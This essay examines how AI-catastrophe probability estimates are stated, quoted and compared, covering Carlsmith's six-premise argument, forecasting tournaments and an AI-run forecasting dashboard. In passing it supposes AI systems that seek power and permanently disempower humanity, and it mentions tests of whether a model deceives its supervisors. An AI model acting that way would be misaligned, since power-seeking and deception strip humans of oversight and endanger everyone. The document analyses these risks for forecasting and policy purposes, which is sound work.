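More evidence won't necessarily bring people's estimates closer together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) points out that optimists and pessimists both expect another year without disaster, so such a year gives neither a reason to change their estimates. They may even react in opposite ways to the same news. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, while an optimist may hope that the scare will push governments to act. The post goes too far in concluding that the evidence can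 never settle the matter. Optimists and pessimists often expect different results from an experiment on, say, whether a model will deceive its supervisors, and the result should then change at least one side's estimate.

### Evan Hubinger's 10%

Several of these objections can be tested on Hubinger's figure for human extinction, ">10% within the next decade". He gave it while agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

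Hubinger's estimate was clearer than most p(doom) estimates because it named both an outcome and a deadline, but it still changed as people repeated it. Maxwell (2026) dropped the "greater than" in the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gave his deadline as 2030, perhaps thinking of Coxon's "end of the decade". This shortened ten years to about four, which makes the same percentage much more alarming. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall in the first four.

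Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, noted that Hubinger had previously put existential risk from AI at around 80%. The newer figure of 10% need not reflect a change of mind, because the older one covered more outcomes and had no ten-year limit.

The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former minister, soon cited the statement in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calling for an international treaty on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against a similar use of such figures, although Jones could have made his case from Hubinger's words alone.

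Others criticized the number itself. Shendruk thought the 10% sounded scientific, as if Hubinger knew something other people didn't, and told her readers it was really "a hunch with a percent sign". A month earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had given CNN a figure of 10–20% but added, as Scribner reported, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Shendruk's first impression fits what Valentine argued two months later, that the public hears an expert's percentage as the result of a calculation. He found no good way to prevent this. A researcher can explain that there are no good models before giving a number, but people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids false precision but loses the estimate. Quoting the median from a survey accurately reports other people's opinions rather than the researcher's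 own. Declining to give a number, as Nanda did, conveys very little.

People who decline to give a number may still appear on lists of p(doom) estimates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the chance of AI wiping out humanity isn't zero but that he has never known how to put an exact number on it. Shendruk's table of estimates includes him at ">0%".

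## Forecasts that split or define the question

### Splitting the argument into steps

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split his estimate by the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, rather than by outcome as Christiano did. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. He set out six premises about such systems and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

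| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
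| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith can change the probability of a premise and recalculate the total. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain, but accepts the other four figures, gets 9.9%. Another reader, who thinks safe systems will be fairly easy to build, gives the third premise 10%, keeps Carlsmith's other figures, and gets 1.3%. Comparing their figures would show these two readers that they disagree about the first three premises and agree about the rest.

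In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to over 10%. The updated forecast still has a defined event and a date, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

Carlsmith warned that the method has its own biases. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the product down. Two premises at 90% each give 81%, but ten give 35%. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

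It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage, so a forecaster still picturing today's world may give the wrong probability for what follows.

The 5% is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people misusing it, so Christiano's 22% for takeover is a closer comparison than his 46%.

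Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can know such a number, and their argument applies to most of his premises as well as to the total. Splitting the forecast makes disagreements easier to find, but the six probabilities are still guesses.

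### Allowing for a bad argument

Carlsmith's premises could also be the wrong way to think about the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this when a risk estimate depends on an argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". An expert who calculates a risk is estimating only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

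Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw.

The formula matters most for people with a very low p(doom). Suppose the risk is 0.01%, as Ball estimates, if his reasoning is sound, and 2% if it isn't. If he is 95% sure of his reasoning, his overall estimate should be about 0.11%, eleven times his original figure. But he may have already allowed for being wrong, in which case he shouldn't adjust it again.

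An estimate like Carlsmith's could move in either direction once it accounts for the chance that the argument behind it is unsound. If there is an 80% chance that his argument is sound, and the risk is 20% if it isn't, his 5% becomes 8%. If the risk is only 1% when the argument fails, the total falls to 4.2%. Choosing between these totals requires a guess about how dangerous AI would be if the best available argument about it were wrong.

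### Asking about conditions and policies

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests giving at least two probabilities. One is the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present methods. The other is the overall chance of doom, which also depends on how sensibly people behave. Giving both would show when people disagree only about politics.

One reader objected that anyone who builds superintelligence will use the methods available at the time, not present ones, and that people disagree about whether those later methods will be good enough. He thought the first number could be much higher than the risk on the current path, and he expected frustrating conversations in which one person quoted it and another mistook it for an overall forecast.

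Instead of a p(doom), Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. One reader's answer depended on how hard AGI turns out to be. If it needs models many times larger than today's, he wanted a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China. If a training run costing under $50 million would be enough, he thought that perhaps no policy could work. Unlike a p(doom) of 90%, this answer conveys that he expects AGI to lead to a loss of human control and that his hopes depend on AGI being expensive.

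Other readers found the question confusing. It doesn't specify whether the policy belongs to the United Nations, American regulators or the people running AI companies, or how much risk of extinction may remain, such as 10% or 1%. Someone replied that people discuss how to fix a door without giving the probability that a new hinge will work. But doors are much easier to predict than history. Another reader imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. He would instead have asked which policies best supported peace between the two countries, and how.

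One proposed alternative was to ask what would reduce the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war. That question is clearer, but answering it still requires estimating both probabilities.

Forecasting the risk with and without a policy can also mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, so a "yes" wouldn't mean that voting for them harms the economy.

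The same could happen with a halt to AI development. Suppose governments halt AI if and only if there is a serious accident. After an accident, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a halt and 30% with one. If there is no accident, the risk is 5%. A forecaster would correctly put the risk at 30% given a halt and 5% given no halt, even though halting cuts the risk in half. To learn whether AI forecasters can distinguish the risk given an action from the action's effect on the risk, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes.

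### Defining the event and the date

The institute also ran the 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. Because they couldn't reward a correct prediction of human extinction, they also rewarded participants in some cases for predicting their peers' answers, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. This gives participants a reason to understand each other's views, but it can't show whose extinction forecast is right.

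The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and Longterm Wiki gives the experts' median as 3%. Debate barely narrowed the gap. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. A clear definition keeps people from answering different questions, but these groups were forecasting the same outcome by the same date and still disagreed about the world. They therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

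More recent forecasts use a lower threshold than extinction. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities every week, and the headline figure is the median of the four. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the answers its panel of human experts gave to a similar question in May and June.

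| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

With three dates, readers can see when the forecasters expect the danger to come. AIRO's forecast is 6% by 2050, but less than a tenth of that probability falls before the end of 2030. The definition excludes a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, so AIRO has a separate forecast for humans losing power.

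The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. These estimates aren't independent, since all four models presumably learned from the same human arguments about AI risk.

AIRO also includes a conditional forecast. Each model predicted the best AI system's score on a capabilities index in March 2027, then estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 assuming a high score, at the 75th percentile of its prediction. That assumption raised the estimated risk from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor, because something like fierce competition between companies could both speed up progress and make them careless.

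AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. This is another reason to trust the 1.42 less than the 0.47%. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

### Whether a good record carries over

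By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

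Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was on the institute's expert panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September.

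So there is good reason to doubt superforecasters' predictions about what AI will be able to do. It is less clear what this means for their low estimates of extinction, which also depend on how society responds and whether capable systems turn against people. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. They could have underestimated how fast the technology would improve but still be right about how gradually it changes the world.

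AIRO's forecast for faster progress still puts the risk by 2030 below 1%, but it is a limited correction for the error because it assumes only one high score in March 2027 and comes from the same models whose judgement is in question.

We can learn more from forecasts with short deadlines. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI will disrupt people's lives within a year at "maybe 20%". He defined disruption as people being unable to go about life normally because they were dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). AIRO's figure for the 12 months from September was 0.01%, 2,000 times lower, but it was for an event that kills some 800 million people, and Shlegeris's event could happen with far fewer deaths.

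By late 2027 people will know whether life has gone on normally, though they might argue over whether misaligned AI caused a particular war. A normal year wouldn't prove Shlegeris wrong, since he gave that an 80% chance. Someone who had considered his 20% and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible should favour the sceptic by about 5 to 4 after one normal year. After five normal years, with both forecasts repeated each year, the odds would be about 3 to 1. Testing forecasts this way is slow, but a p(doom) without a deadline can't be tested at all.

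Careful wording that makes a forecast easier to check may also make it harder for the public to take seriously. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried the threat in dry qualifiers, and he wonders why people who expect an apocalypse discuss it so calmly.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Someone who is unsure of a number can give a range instead, such as 5–40%. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says most people should. A range shows that the forecast is rough, but not whether the forecaster has weighed strong evidence on both sides or has hardly any evidence.

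*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a method that separates the two. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures how much you don't know.

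For AI, an expert would say how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Whatever remains is ignorance. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against, and Lohn calculates probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides. Two experts can then both give a p(doom) of 25% and mean very different things:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
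|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |

The method also handles complete ignorance differently from ordinary probability. Alexander argued in 2024 that someone who knew nothing would have to put the chance of doom at 50%. In Lohn's terms, that person would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, which expresses their ignorance more naturally than 50% does.

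A single probability is less helpful when someone has to combine several people's answers. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to handle their disagreement. Both calculations treat the experts as independent, although people who study AI risk have often read the same arguments. Lohn has another technique for experts who share evidence, but an analyst has to know that they do.

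Lohn accepts that these methods can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable". Experts have also had more practice with probabilities than with these methods. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would help a government decide whether to pay for more research, which is most useful when ignorance is high. But if a catastrophe had a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, the government would still need some idea of where the risk lies between those figures to decide how much to give up to prevent it.
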